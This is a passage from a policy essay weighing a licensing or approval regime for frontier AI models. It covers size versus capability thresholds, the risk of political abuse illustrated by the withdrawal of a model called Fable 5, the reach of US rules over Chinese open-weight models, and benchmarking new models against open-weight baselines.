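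The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which placed greater duties on larger developers. Anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a review of it. But size is a poor guide to danger if a small company can take powerful open weights and retrain them to be better at hacking. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that company, and the government could pay for its tests. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would deal with much of the remaining problem.

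The objection about political power is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute argues that a choke point "designed with the best of intentions" will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The institute would prefer that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI for a few weeks before release. China shows that a state can use approval to control what chatbots say about politics. In the United States, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observes that the administration already had a fraught relationship with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the administration withdrew Fable 5 for safety or to hurt a company it disliked.

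However, that happened without a licensing law. Officials used export rules written for other purposes, and their letter gave no details of their concerns. A statute could make them publish their criteria, explain each refusal and answer to a court within days. It could also limit them to specific dangers, such as help with weapons or attacks on software, and forbid them to consider political opinions in a model's output. A determined administration could still pressure a company in private, but the company would have a law to cite when it refused, which OpenAI did not have in June.

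Finally, an American approval system has no authority over a Chinese company's open weights. Joseph Hoefer, an AI adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If the government holds back an American model while a similar Chinese one is free to download, it penalises American companies without protecting anyone. It may even help the Chinese model spread, since a foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight because of a letter from Washington has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

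Supporters of approval reply that it is most useful for models that are ahead of any that people can download. If the best open-weight model is four months behind, a 30-day review of a new closed model delays a capability that foreign developers have not yet matched, and defenders can use the time. A sensible law would therefore compare each new model with the open-weight models already available and quickly approve those that add little. By that standard, the government would probably have left Fable 5 online, because Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had reported.
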